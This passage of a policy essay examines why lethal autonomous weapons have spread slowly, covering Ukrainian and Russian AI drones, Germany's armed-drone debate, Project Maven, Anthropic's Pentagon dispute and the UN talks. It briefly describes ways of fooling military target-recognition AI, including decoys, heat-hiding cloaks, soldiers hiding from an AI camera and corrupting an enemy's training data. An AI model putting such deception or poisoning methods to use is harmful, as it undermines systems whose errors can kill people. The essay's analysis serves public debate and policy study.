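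In 2024 Ukraine ordered only 10,000 drones with AI guidance, equal to half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds its factories made that year. Orders have grown since. In July 2026 Germany, which had argued for years over arming its own drones, agreed to pay for 50,000 Ukrainian FPV drones with "autonomous targeting software" from the American company Auterion (Chiu, 2026, *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine*). The phrase could mean that either the pilot or the drone picks the target, but with most products sold this way in Ukraine, the pilot does.

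Slow approvals cannot explain the modest start. Before 2022, testing and approving an uncrewed system in Ukraine took one to two years on average, and the government has since cut that to as little as two weeks. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026) reported 650 approvals between January and late September alone. Ukraine also still relies on pilots. It trained more than 50,000 in 2025 and continues to recruit because, Steckler found, people outperform the fully autonomous systems now available.

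Ukraine also countered jamming with fiber-optic drones, which unroll a thin cable behind them so the pilot can keep control without a radio signal. The cable adds weight and limits range, but it needs no advanced software. Of the 650 systems approved in 2026, 231 were fiber-optic. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that these drones now make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. If Ukraine had wanted machines to choose targets and held back only from unease, it would probably have kept building software. Instead it bought many fiber-optic drones, which keep a person in control and already work.

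Some of the restraint is deliberate, however. CSIS found that the military's long-term aim is to automate everything except the decision to attack, and companies such as the drone maker Quantum Systems told CSIS that ethics was one reason to keep people in charge. Ukrainians also debate the ethics of battlefield AI publicly, and UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* took up the subject in 2026. But CSIS concluded that immature technology was the main reason full autonomy was missing. Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon at the time, and no senior review like the Pentagon's.

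Less obviously, public fear abroad could have slowed Ukraine's programs, because Ukraine depends on weapons from countries where campaigners against autonomous weapons are active. The German purchase suggests that donors were not very uneasy, at least about terminal guidance.

### Why the software still needs a pilot

The hardest technical problem is recognizing a target in a cluttered place where the enemy is trying to fool the software. Existing models are reasonably good at finding familiar kinds of military equipment and people, but much worse at judging context. A burned-out tank looks a lot like a working one. The Russian and Ukrainian armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so the software can't determine a vehicle's side from its type alone, and soldiers also ride in ordinary vans.

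Deception makes it harder for AI to identify targets. Both sides put out inflatable tanks and plywood guns, and use smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. Steckler recalls that U.S. Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Developers can retrain a model when a new trick appears, but the enemy invents another. Attacking a plywood gun with a piloted drone wastes a few hundred dollars, but an autonomous drone that mistakes its own side's trench for the enemy's may kill the people who launched it.

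Recognition software that could once lock on only from 300 meters now does so from about a kilometer in combat and up to two in good conditions. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), a September 2026 article for the Russian state outlet RT, quoted Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, as saying that Russian software could recognize a soldier by the presence of a weapon. That is an advance, but detecting a weapon doesn't show whether the soldier is surrendering.

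**Computing power.** A small drone has to carry its own computer and the battery to run it, which limits its computing power. This limit causes the 30 percent gap Steckler reports between object-detection models on small devices and their laboratory versions. Video arrives at 30 or more frames a second, and finding a route without satellite signals works best with several kinds of sensor, each of which adds weight and uses power. Models that can reason about a scene take far longer than a battle allows. The strongest AI models of 2026 run in data centers, so a drone that has lost its link cannot use them.

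Better chips have eased this limit. Russia and Ukraine both use Nvidia's Jetson processors, and Ukrainian companies have run target recognition on very cheap hardware. Larger aircraft have more room, and Steckler expects designs such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, a jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, will soon have the computing power they need. The small, disposable drones that cause most of the deaths in Ukraine will take longer.

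A recognition model needs thousands of labeled examples, and battlefields keep changing. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and it still uses remote staff to help cars through difficult situations. Nobody has comparable data for conditions such as a trench line in fog. Satellite images are also less useful for navigating a low-flying drone than a high-flying one, because the ground looks so different from close up.

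Ukraine has done more than most countries to prepare combat data for training AI. Volunteers and companies helped its defense ministry label a large collection of combat footage, and approved manufacturers can train their models on parts of it inside a protected system. The ministry's team found that small models trained for one job, such as analyzing footage from one type of drone, were much more accurate than a single large one. Russia gathers data by using its drones in combat. A country at peace cannot easily copy either approach. In 2024 the manager of a U.S. Army AI project said the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabeled.

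The fourth limit is testing, because it takes many trials to prove that a weapon rarely makes a serious mistake. To be 95 percent confident that a drone attacks the wrong thing no more than one time in a hundred, testers would need about 300 trials without a mistake. For one time in a thousand, they would need about 3,000. The trials would have to resemble battlefield conditions, and testers would have to start again after a major change to the software.

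Ukraine's two-week approvals do not solve this problem. They work because a person controls the drone and a failure costs little. One soldier told Steckler that if a weapon goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." That rule is sensible when a drone misses its target, but poor when a drone might attack a hospital. Testing has become harder in the United States because the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent in May 2025.

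By late 2026, engineers had largely worked out how to keep a drone locked on a target that a person had picked, and chips and modules had become cheap enough to put on ordinary drones. Judging context and proving reliability remained hard. In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news agency article, concluded that AI could help drones navigate, recognize targets and correct course under jamming but could not yet fully replace the operator. The head of The Fourth Law called progress on drone swarms "overstated" in January, and the swarms being tested still had at least one pilot in control.

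Defense against drones is an easier case because an attack drone stands out against the sky much more than a soldier does in the woods. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reported that more than a dozen AI-driven gun turrets stood near Kyiv in October.

### Russia's armed robot and its self-guided drones

Russia's record starts with its army's failed 2018 trial of the Uran-9 in Syria. The Uran-9 was a tracked, remote-controlled ground robot with a 30-millimeter cannon and antitank missiles. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defense ministry institute, told a conference that year that operators had lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among buildings, they could control it from only 300 to 500 meters away. The cannon fired late or failed, the robot could not shoot accurately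 on the move, and its sights spotted targets at about two kilometers instead of the expected six. He thought ground robots would be unable to take on classic combat tasks for another 10 to 15 years.

These problems resemble those of SWORDS, the armed robot that American soldiers put behind sandbags in Iraq. The Russian army faced neither a campaign against killer robots nor a free press, but concrete blocked its radio signals too.

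Russia did better in the air with a very different kind of machine, the V2U. Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reported that as recently as March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, was telling interviewers that killer robots were not yet on the battlefield. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reached a similar conclusion in June, although Russia had by then been using the V2U for months.

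*Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025) describes a small propeller-driven drone with a warhead of about three kilograms. Ukrainian officers first noticed the V2U at a military festival in Kazan in September 2024, and its first known attack came in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence thinks it navigates by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the ground. It carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer on a Chinese circuit board, and the Ukrainians say its software can search for and select targets. By mid-May 2025 Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day.

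The best-known attack took place that month in the village of Velykyi Burluk. Beskrestnov, who had inspected recovered V2Us, said that seven V2Us detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, formed a circle and attacked. Their wings were painted different colors, apparently to help them identify one another. Long War Journal concluded that either the software could not reliably distinguish civilian targets from military ones, or someone had programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets.

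A third possibility is that an operator chose the market in May. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from April 2026, reported that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still contained mobile network modems, which would have let a person steer them. Ukrainians first recovered V2Us with no modem in October and November. The attack is therefore weaker evidence that a machine chose the target than its fame suggests.

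The later drones are better evidence because they had no modem, so nobody could have controlled them in flight. A missing modem does not prove that a drone picks its own targets, since LUCAS and many other weapons fly to preset coordinates. But the V2U also carries a computer powerful enough to recognize objects, and it reportedly runs a well-known open-source program that does so. On this basis, CSIS judged that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian analysts, who have reasons to portray Russia as reckless, though missing modems would be hard to fake across many wrecks.

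The cheaper Molniya may matter more. Russian volunteers first built this foam and plywood drone in garages for about $300 each, and the state then paid for mass production. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, against about 400 Lancets, loitering munitions that cost around $50,000 each. Early Molniyas had only basic terminal guidance. An operator locked on to a target, and the software followed whatever moved and stood out from the background but could not identify it.

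In July 2026, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) described new AI-enabled Molniya drones that may escape ordinary drone detectors, presumably because many of those listen for radio signals. Three days later, a drone with no link to its operator chose its own targets in the same region and killed three civilians, according to an opinion piece, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026). Other accounts point the same way. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (AIN, 2026) said in November that Ukrainian intelligence was also reporting Russian cruise missiles able to search for and choose their targets. According to the RT article, Beskrestnov also listed the V2U and the new Molniya as autonomous, said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine, and acknowledged that Ukraine was not yet using the technology on a large scale. RT had an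 obvious reason to publicize those remarks, and Beskrestnov, as an adviser who wants more money for drones, had a reason to make them.

A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described an earlier case, in which Libyan government forces used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. As with the V2U, the lack of a data link does not show whether a person or software chose the target.

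### How little anyone knows about China

American officials warn about China most often, and the evidence on it is the thinnest. In April 2018 its diplomats said at the UN talks that they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. China's definition would cover hardly any real weapons, because it included only those that nobody could stop once they had started and that could teach themselves new behavior.

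In November 2019 Mark Esper, then the U.S. defense secretary, said that Chinese companies were selling drones they advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Advertisements are weak evidence of what a drone can do, and Esper was trying to persuade other countries not to buy Chinese technology. In 2020 a Chinese state research institute released a video of a truck that launches dozens of loitering munitions from tubes. The video did not show whether people or software would choose the targets. China had bought Israel's Harpy loitering munition years earlier. Steckler reports that China has more recently been training soldiers to mislead an enemy's AI, for example by corrupting its data.

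China has not fought a major war since 1979, so no opponent has taken apart a Chinese drone as Ukrainians have done with Russia's V2U. The Chinese armed forces may have thousands of weapons that choose their own targets, or they may have none that they trust. Robert Work warned of a rival more willing to hand decisions to machines. He could be right about China, but the public evidence doesn't show it.

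### What the comparison can bear

| Country | Influence of campaigners | Military need | What it was using by late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Some, through voters and donors | Survival, with constant jamming | Terminal guidance in growing numbers; people choose nearly all targets | Good: interviews and official figures |
| Russia | Almost none | A large war, with constant jamming | Mostly piloted drones; some that reportedly choose their own targets | Fair: recovered drones, but mainly Ukrainian accounts |
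| China | Almost none | No current war | Advertised and demonstrated weapons; no known combat use | Poor |
| United States | Active campaign | Wars far from home | No reported attack weapon that chooses its own targets | Fair: open budgets, secret reviews |

Russia has gone furthest in adopting military autonomy, followed by Ukraine and then the United States. This order fits the fear explanation, since Russia can ignore campaigners, but it also fits how badly each army needed drones that work under jamming. Russia and Ukraine need them every day.

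Russia's own history is more useful, because its politics stayed roughly constant. Campaigners had no more influence over the Russian army in 2015 than in 2025, yet Russia had no known drone that hunted vehicles by itself until the war was three years old. The need and the hardware had changed. The family of Nvidia computers that the V2U uses went on sale only in 2022. If fear had been the main thing slowing these weapons everywhere, Russia should have had one much earlier.

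Public attitudes may still have made a difference, because whether software is good enough depends partly on how many mistakes a government will accept, and voters may influence that judgment. CSIS found that Russia kept deploying and adjusting the V2U despite civilian casualties. An army that does not mind hitting a market can use software that another army would reject. As with Britain's Brimstone missile, though, voters' influence would come from concern about civilian deaths rather than fear of killer robots.

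Labor is also cheaper in Ukraine and Russia. A drone manufacturer in Kyiv told Steckler that its average worker earned $500 a month, about a tenth of the pay for comparable American work, and Russia's low-paid workforce includes young African women coerced into assembling drones. An American manufacturer who has to avoid Chinese components told Steckler that building a drone costs "literally 100 times" more. Cheap labor and Chinese parts, which have nothing to do with public opinion, make it affordable to launch drones that mostly fail, and therefore to try out unreliable software on some of them.

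Secrecy also distorts the comparison, which includes the weapons that Russia and China used but omits any they quietly abandoned. Ukraine's government is open about drone numbers but refuses to discuss how its long-range drones find their targets.

Evidence from Ukraine and Russia also gives the organizational explanation some support. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defense analyst, told Steckler that Ukraine's most senior leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fiber-optic ones, because they seemed too primitive. The leaders relented when frontline troops demanded the drones. In Russia, the state-backed company Kronshtadt promised swarms of cooperating drones for years but never delivered any that outsiders could confirm, and by August 2025 observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. The Molniya drone, by contrast, came out of a garage. Large military institutions were slow in both countries,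 and public fear did not contribute to the delays.

The comparison therefore weakens the claim that fear was the main thing slowing autonomy programs, but it doesn't show what was. Ukraine will be a better test in a year or two, because it can buy the same chips as Russia, faces the same jamming and is shorter of soldiers. If Russian drones are still choosing their own targets successfully by then and Ukraine still insists on a pilot, technology will no longer explain the difference. Moral restraint, either in Ukraine or among its donors, will look like a much better explanation.

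## Cases where public opposition had an effect

In a few cases, public opposition changed what a government, a company or an army did with military technology. The clearest case is Germany, which took about a decade to put missiles on its drones.

### Germany's armed drones

In 2014 the defense committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, held a public hearing on armed drones. In 2016 the defense ministry chose the Heron TP, a large Israeli surveillance drone that can carry missiles. A lawsuit by an American competitor delayed the lease, and the Social Democrats (SPD), the junior partner in Angela Merkel's coalition, refused to approve it before the 2017 election. The budget committee approved the lease in June 2018 (DW, *German MPs approve leasing arms-capable drones*, 2018), but it covered only unarmed reconnaissance, according to Shephard Media's *Germany bites the bullet and arms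 Heron TPs*.

The Free Democrats (FDP), a pro-business party then in opposition, kept pushing for armed drones. Parliament rejected an FDP motion to buy or lease them as soon as possible. In December 2020 the FDP (2020) proposed arming the Heron TP quickly and asked for a progress report by the end of January. That same month the SPD withheld its support. Norbert Walter-Borjans, one of its two leaders, said that the line between protecting soldiers and killing by joystick was wafer-thin. The SPD's defense spokesman in parliament gave up his post in protest.

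| Party | While the drones stayed unarmed | April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) | Led the government; wanted missiles | In opposition; welcomed the missiles, attacked the conditions |
| Social Democrats (SPD) | Junior partner; accepted the drones, blocked the missiles | Led the government; in favor |
| Free Democrats (FDP) | In opposition; wanted missiles quickly | In government; in favor |
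| Greens | In opposition; against | In government; in favor, with conditions |
| The Left | In opposition; against | In opposition; against |

On April 6, 2022, the defense and budget committees approved the purchase of 140 missiles, 60 for training and 80 for operations, for 152.6 million euros. The conditions reflected the earlier worries. Overt Defense (2022) reported that operators had to be stationed in the area where the drones flew, and that the government had to write binding rules for the drones' use. The Bundestag must also explicitly approve any use of the missiles. Thorsten Frei, a senior Christian Democrat, complained that the SPD had attached a declaration of mistrust in the armed forces to the decision (Frei (2022), in *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig*). Janine Wissler of the Left objected to the missiles themselves, and GNA's *German lawmakers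 clear way for purchase of armed drones* quoted her saying that armed drones were "not for protecting lives".

The length of the delay depends on the starting point. Jennings (2022) wrote of more than a decade of deliberation. The approval came eight years after the hearing and six years after the ministry chose the aircraft. The most defensible figure is just under four years, from June 2018 to April 2022. During that time Germany had a contract for a drone that could carry missiles, and the ministry wanted the missiles, but one governing party refused. The lawsuit accounts for part of the delay before 2018.

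The SPD could do this because the Bundestag votes on military deployments abroad, and its budget committee has to approve every arms purchase above 25 million euros. The party had won only about a fifth of the vote, but the coalition needed its support, so it had something close to a veto. American voters who dislike armed drones have no comparable party to vote for.

Germany's delay ended because the SPD, the Greens and the FDP agreed to arm the drones in their coalition agreement of late 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine. The invasion gets much of the credit, and it probably made the vote quicker and easier. AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022) described a country "shaken by Russia's invasion", and the defense ministry said the attack had reinforced the urgency of equipping the armed forces.

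The German dispute over the Heron TP drone is the best evidence that public unease had an effect, but the Heron TP is not autonomous. A crew on the ground flies it and decides when to fire. German critics worried about killing at a distance and about American drone strikes on suspected terrorists at least as much as about machines making decisions. Even so, Germans who were uneasy about a piloted drone before 2022 would probably have been more uneasy about one that chose its own targets.

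The effect of public opposition in Germany is less clear now. In February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved 540 million euros for one-way attack drones from the German companies Helsing and Stark Defence, and the government plans to buy tens of thousands of them (dpa's *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026)). Germany had spent years arguing over 140 missiles, but it approved this much larger purchase less than four years after settling that argument.

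### Google and Project Maven

Opposition inside companies has produced results faster than opposition in parliaments. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to have software find vehicles, buildings and people in drone video, which analysts could not watch fast enough. Google supplied some of the software. When its employees found out in early 2018, more than 3,000 signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out building weapons. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

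The protesters got what they asked for from Google, but they had little effect on Maven. Other contractors took over the work, and Palantir, a data analysis company, built the system that commanders now use. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract for the system worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google's contract had been worth a small fraction of that.

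Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven. The official said the software raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If the official's figure is right, software no longer limited the pace of bombing.

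Processing a target faster does not mean identifying it correctly, and the official had a reason to give a large number. Steckler also doubts that the bombing achieved much strategically. Still, such numbers would be unlikely if protest had crippled the program. Google's departure may have delayed Maven by some months while others learned the work, but any such delay ended long before the war with Iran.

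Project Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because people approve the targets and other people strike them. The Google employees who protested it objected to contributing to killing, not to autonomous weapons. Their protest therefore tested whether engineers can withhold a technology from the military. They could withhold it only from their own company's contract, because the Pentagon had other suppliers.

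Google's abstention did not last either. By the end of 2022 it had a share of the Pentagon's new cloud contract, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025, less than seven years after promising not to build weapons, it removed that promise from its AI principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. Some employees complained, but there was no revolt like the one in 2018. By 2025 Google had laid off thousands of people and dismissed dozens who protested against its contract with the Israeli government, so fear of losing their jobs may explain the muted response as well as a change of heart would.

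### Anthropic's refusal

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with the company's management, not its staff. Anthropic had let the military use Claude on classified networks, including in Maven, but its terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth ordered AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use," which ruled out both exceptions, and Anthropic refused to drop them. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries.

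Anthropic gave a technical reason for its position on weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that using it this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He conceded that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. His judgment matches the evidence from Ukraine, where people still outperform the software, and Anthropic had little to gain commercially from a fight with one of its largest potential customers. Still, a company could present a moral objection or a concern for its reputation as an engineering judgment.

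Courts have split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which it made under two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the designation under the other law could stand. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The September ruling still stood as of mid-November.

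The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has not visibly delayed a weapon. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of the break. The war with Iran began on February 28, just as the dispute reached its peak, and the Washington Post later reported that the military had used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. The Pentagon had given itself six months to phase out Anthropic's products, so it kept using the model for work the company permitted while punishing the company for refusing to permit other uses.

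The effect on other suppliers may be more important. A company that now writes a limit on autonomous weapons into its terms knows the possible consequences. The appeals court's reasoning increases the risk, because any developer can influence its own models. If the ruling survives, refusals like Google's in 2018 will become riskier for companies, whatever the public thinks of them.

### ATLAS and the headlines

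The clearest American case of a "killer robot" scare is the reaction to the Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS) in early 2019. In a notice on a federal contracting website, the Army asked companies for ideas for ground vehicles that could "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than crews could by hand. The website Quartz ran a story about AI-powered killing machines. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, said the Army's wording was essentially the UN's definition of lethal autonomy.

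Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* attributes much of the public alarm to military vocabulary. Soldiers use "lethality" for almost anything that improves a weapon, including a better infrared sight, and "engage" can mean talking to a village elder. The Army wanted software that would spot targets and help aim the gun while a soldier kept control of the trigger.

After the headlines, the Army added a paragraph to the ATLAS notice saying the system would be consistent with the Pentagon's legal and ethical standards, particularly Directive 3000.09. The Army insisted that a person would always make the decision to fire. Defense One ran a headline saying the military was changing its "killing machine" program, but the article explained that only the notice had changed. By the fall of 2020 the Army was demonstrating a prototype in which software found targets and proposed them to a gunner,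 as it had originally requested. The Army does not appear to have bought ATLAS in numbers since, but this is common for Army prototypes.

The scare led the Army to add a paragraph to the notice and perhaps caused it some weeks of embarrassment. The military's early response supports the fear explanation more than this outcome does. Within hours of the notice going online, and before Quartz published anything, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan's office at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was contacting the Army to head off what he feared would be a "firestorm" of bad coverage. Shanahan had run Project Maven when Google's employees protested. He had seen one public outcry, expected another and acted on that expectation, and such behavior might leave no trace in a program's files.

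Shanahan tried to change the announcement, but he is not reported to have asked the Army to drop the software. If his reaction was typical, fear of the public made officials careful about their wording, which is a smaller effect than stopping a weapon. That caution could have made the whole subject seem more forbidden than it was under the rules.

The same article cites culture as the reason the Pentagon was not building weapons that kill without a human decision. Its reporter had talked with officers and officials about this for at least eight years, and all of them said they wanted AI to help people, not replace them. They believed that trained people were the American military's main advantage. Officers have reasons to say this to a journalist, but the view also has a drawback for them, since it would rule out weapons that some of their rivals want.

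### A bomb that stigma helped end

For comparison, production of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a cluster bomb made by the American company Textron, did end under public pressure. Its guided version, the CBU-105, was a canister of vehicle-seeking munitions that American aircraft dropped in Iraq in 2003.

In August 2016 Textron told investors that it would stop making its cluster bomb because orders had fallen and the political environment had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. The US Air Force had stopped buying the bomb years earlier, so Textron depended entirely on those sales. India had ordered 512 and Saudi Arabia 1,300. In 2015 Saudi Arabia and its allies began using the bombs in Yemen, where Human Rights Watch photographed munitions that had failed to explode. In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended deliveries of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia, and a month later the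 House of Representatives came within 12 votes of banning those deliveries by law.

The maker itself attributed a commercial decision to public pressure. No such direct link exists for any of the autonomous weapons programs.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, production and transfer of nearly all such weapons. More than 100 countries have joined, though the United States has not. The treaty still gave banks and pension funds grounds to exclude companies that make cluster bombs, and Norway's state fund had already dropped Textron's shares. American law also began to restrict exports of cluster munitions with high failure rates.

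Unexploded bomblets from cluster munitions had been killing farmers and children since the bombing of Laos in the 1960s and 1970s, so campaigners could bring survivors to the negotiations. Autonomous weapons have reportedly killed few civilians, all recently, and in most cases nobody can prove that software chose the target. The attack on the market in Velykyi Burluk might have given the campaign against autonomous weapons similar evidence, but a person may have steered those drones.

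Textron lost sales because its customers needed permission from a government that had become nervous. Makers of autonomous weapons and their components, by contrast, are getting larger orders every year from Germany, Ukraine and the Pentagon.

A cluster bomb is a physical object that an inspector can examine, but the difference between a drone that follows a locked target and one that picks its own is in the software, so an army can turn the first into the second with an update.

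Opposition to the Sensor Fuzed Weapon had little to do with fear of machines that choose targets. The weapon did choose which vehicles to hit, but critics mainly objected that its munitions might not explode. The treaty even exempts weapons that carry fewer than ten munitions, provided that each one can detect and attack a single target and can destroy or deactivate itself. The negotiators treated a munition's ability to find its own target as a protection for civilians. Textron's bomb did not qualify because it carried too many munitions.

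Stigma also has limits. The Air Force kept its stock of the bombs. In 2017 the Pentagon dropped a plan to give up its less reliable cluster munitions by the end of 2018, and in 2023 the United States sent older cluster shells to Ukraine, which had run short of ordinary ones. Lithuania left the treaty banning cluster munitions in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack. The threat from a serious enemy weakened this norm too, although it was stronger than any norm against autonomous weapons.

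One ban came before there were many victims. In 1995 governments agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, under the same UN convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon cancelled a laser rifle at about the same time. Campaigners like this precedent, but armies had little need for blinding lasers because they had many other ways to disable a soldier, and the ban still allowed lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Armies have a stronger need for autonomy because it solves the problem of jamming, which every army at the front in Ukraine faces.

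### The talks in Geneva

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has run for about fourteen years, slightly longer than the campaign against cluster munitions had run when Textron stopped making them. Many governments support it, but it has not secured a treaty. The talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons require consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a decision. The talks collapsed in December 2021 over a ban that many countries wanted. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, listed the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the ban's opponents.

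Two years later the members gave a group of experts, chaired by the Netherlands, the more modest job of drafting elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. Support for moving on to negotiations grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

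The group adopted its report on September 4, 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays the Washington Post's account of the last day, when American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document. By then officials had switched off the UN's cameras and asked outside observers to leave. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number many other countries had. The two delegations removed the requirements that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users weigh ethical considerations, and that people review the military targets AI identifies before an attack. Human Rights Watch added that the final version also dropped references to the design and development of the weapons, and to the ability to trace how a system reached a decision.

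The group kept restrictions on weapons that cannot be used within the laws of war and a statement that human control and judgment are necessary to comply with international law. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The group also agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which earlier rounds had failed to do. It covers weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without an operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the wording leaves much open to interpretation. An earlier draft counted only components that were functionally integrated with the weapon. The adopted version counts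 components "operating together" and depends on what they can do, so it could cover a distant sensor that might feed data to an autonomous weapon. Both sides may have accepted the definition because each could read it its own way.

Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), also summarizing the Post, notes that several of the provisions the United States removed resemble ones in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive. The deletions are therefore weak evidence of what the Pentagon wants to build. Washington probably objects more to being bound by others than to the rules themselves. It can waive or rewrite a directive, and in September it was rewriting this one. The change in its UN votes also suggests that it objects to being bound. In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI. It later voted against a similar one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and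 Burundi, and complained that the resolution risked leading to a global system of regulation (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

The members met again in November to decide what to do with the experts' text. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* listed 98 countries that supported the idea or were open to it.

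*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text weakened during the last night of talks. Løvold works for Lex International, which lobbies for a treaty, so the account is not neutral, but it is specific. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the draft still called for states to negotiate prohibitions and restrictions. Russia's delegates reportedly had no instructions allowing them to agree to any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

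The UN talks gave the experts a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterward whether it will be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a significant step forward, while campaigners called it watered down. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador said, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

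The talks have so far had no measurable effect on weapons programs. No government has cancelled or postponed a program because of them, and the countries with the most advanced programs can veto any rule they dislike. In the dissertation *Fighting in the Future Tense*, Sherman (2022) asked why the United States kept developing autonomous weapons while arguments against them gained ground abroad. Sherman concluded that the norm of restraint that diplomats and campaigners were building had collided with the American defense establishment's own norm, a duty to innovate before its rivals did. The officials who decide on weapons mostly follow the norm of innovation.

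Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty will now have to negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The ban on cluster munitions came about this way. After talks under the convention stalled in 2006, Norway invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they finished in under two years. The United States, Russia and China did not join, but the treaty still frightened investors and embarrassed an American company's customers. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have similar effects only if important buyers signed it. Ukraine is very unlikely to sign during the war, and Germany has just ordered thousands of attack drones.

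## The record of forecasts

The best indicators for forecasting the spread of autonomous weapons depend on why it has been slow. If public fear held the weapons back, polls and elections should matter, and purchases could jump within months of a change in mood. If the habits of the armed services did, budgets, promotions and training courses are better guides, and those change over years. If the technology did, test results and the price of small computers are the better guides. Pentagon officials have published forecasts about military robots for two decades, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to see where the forecasts went wrong.

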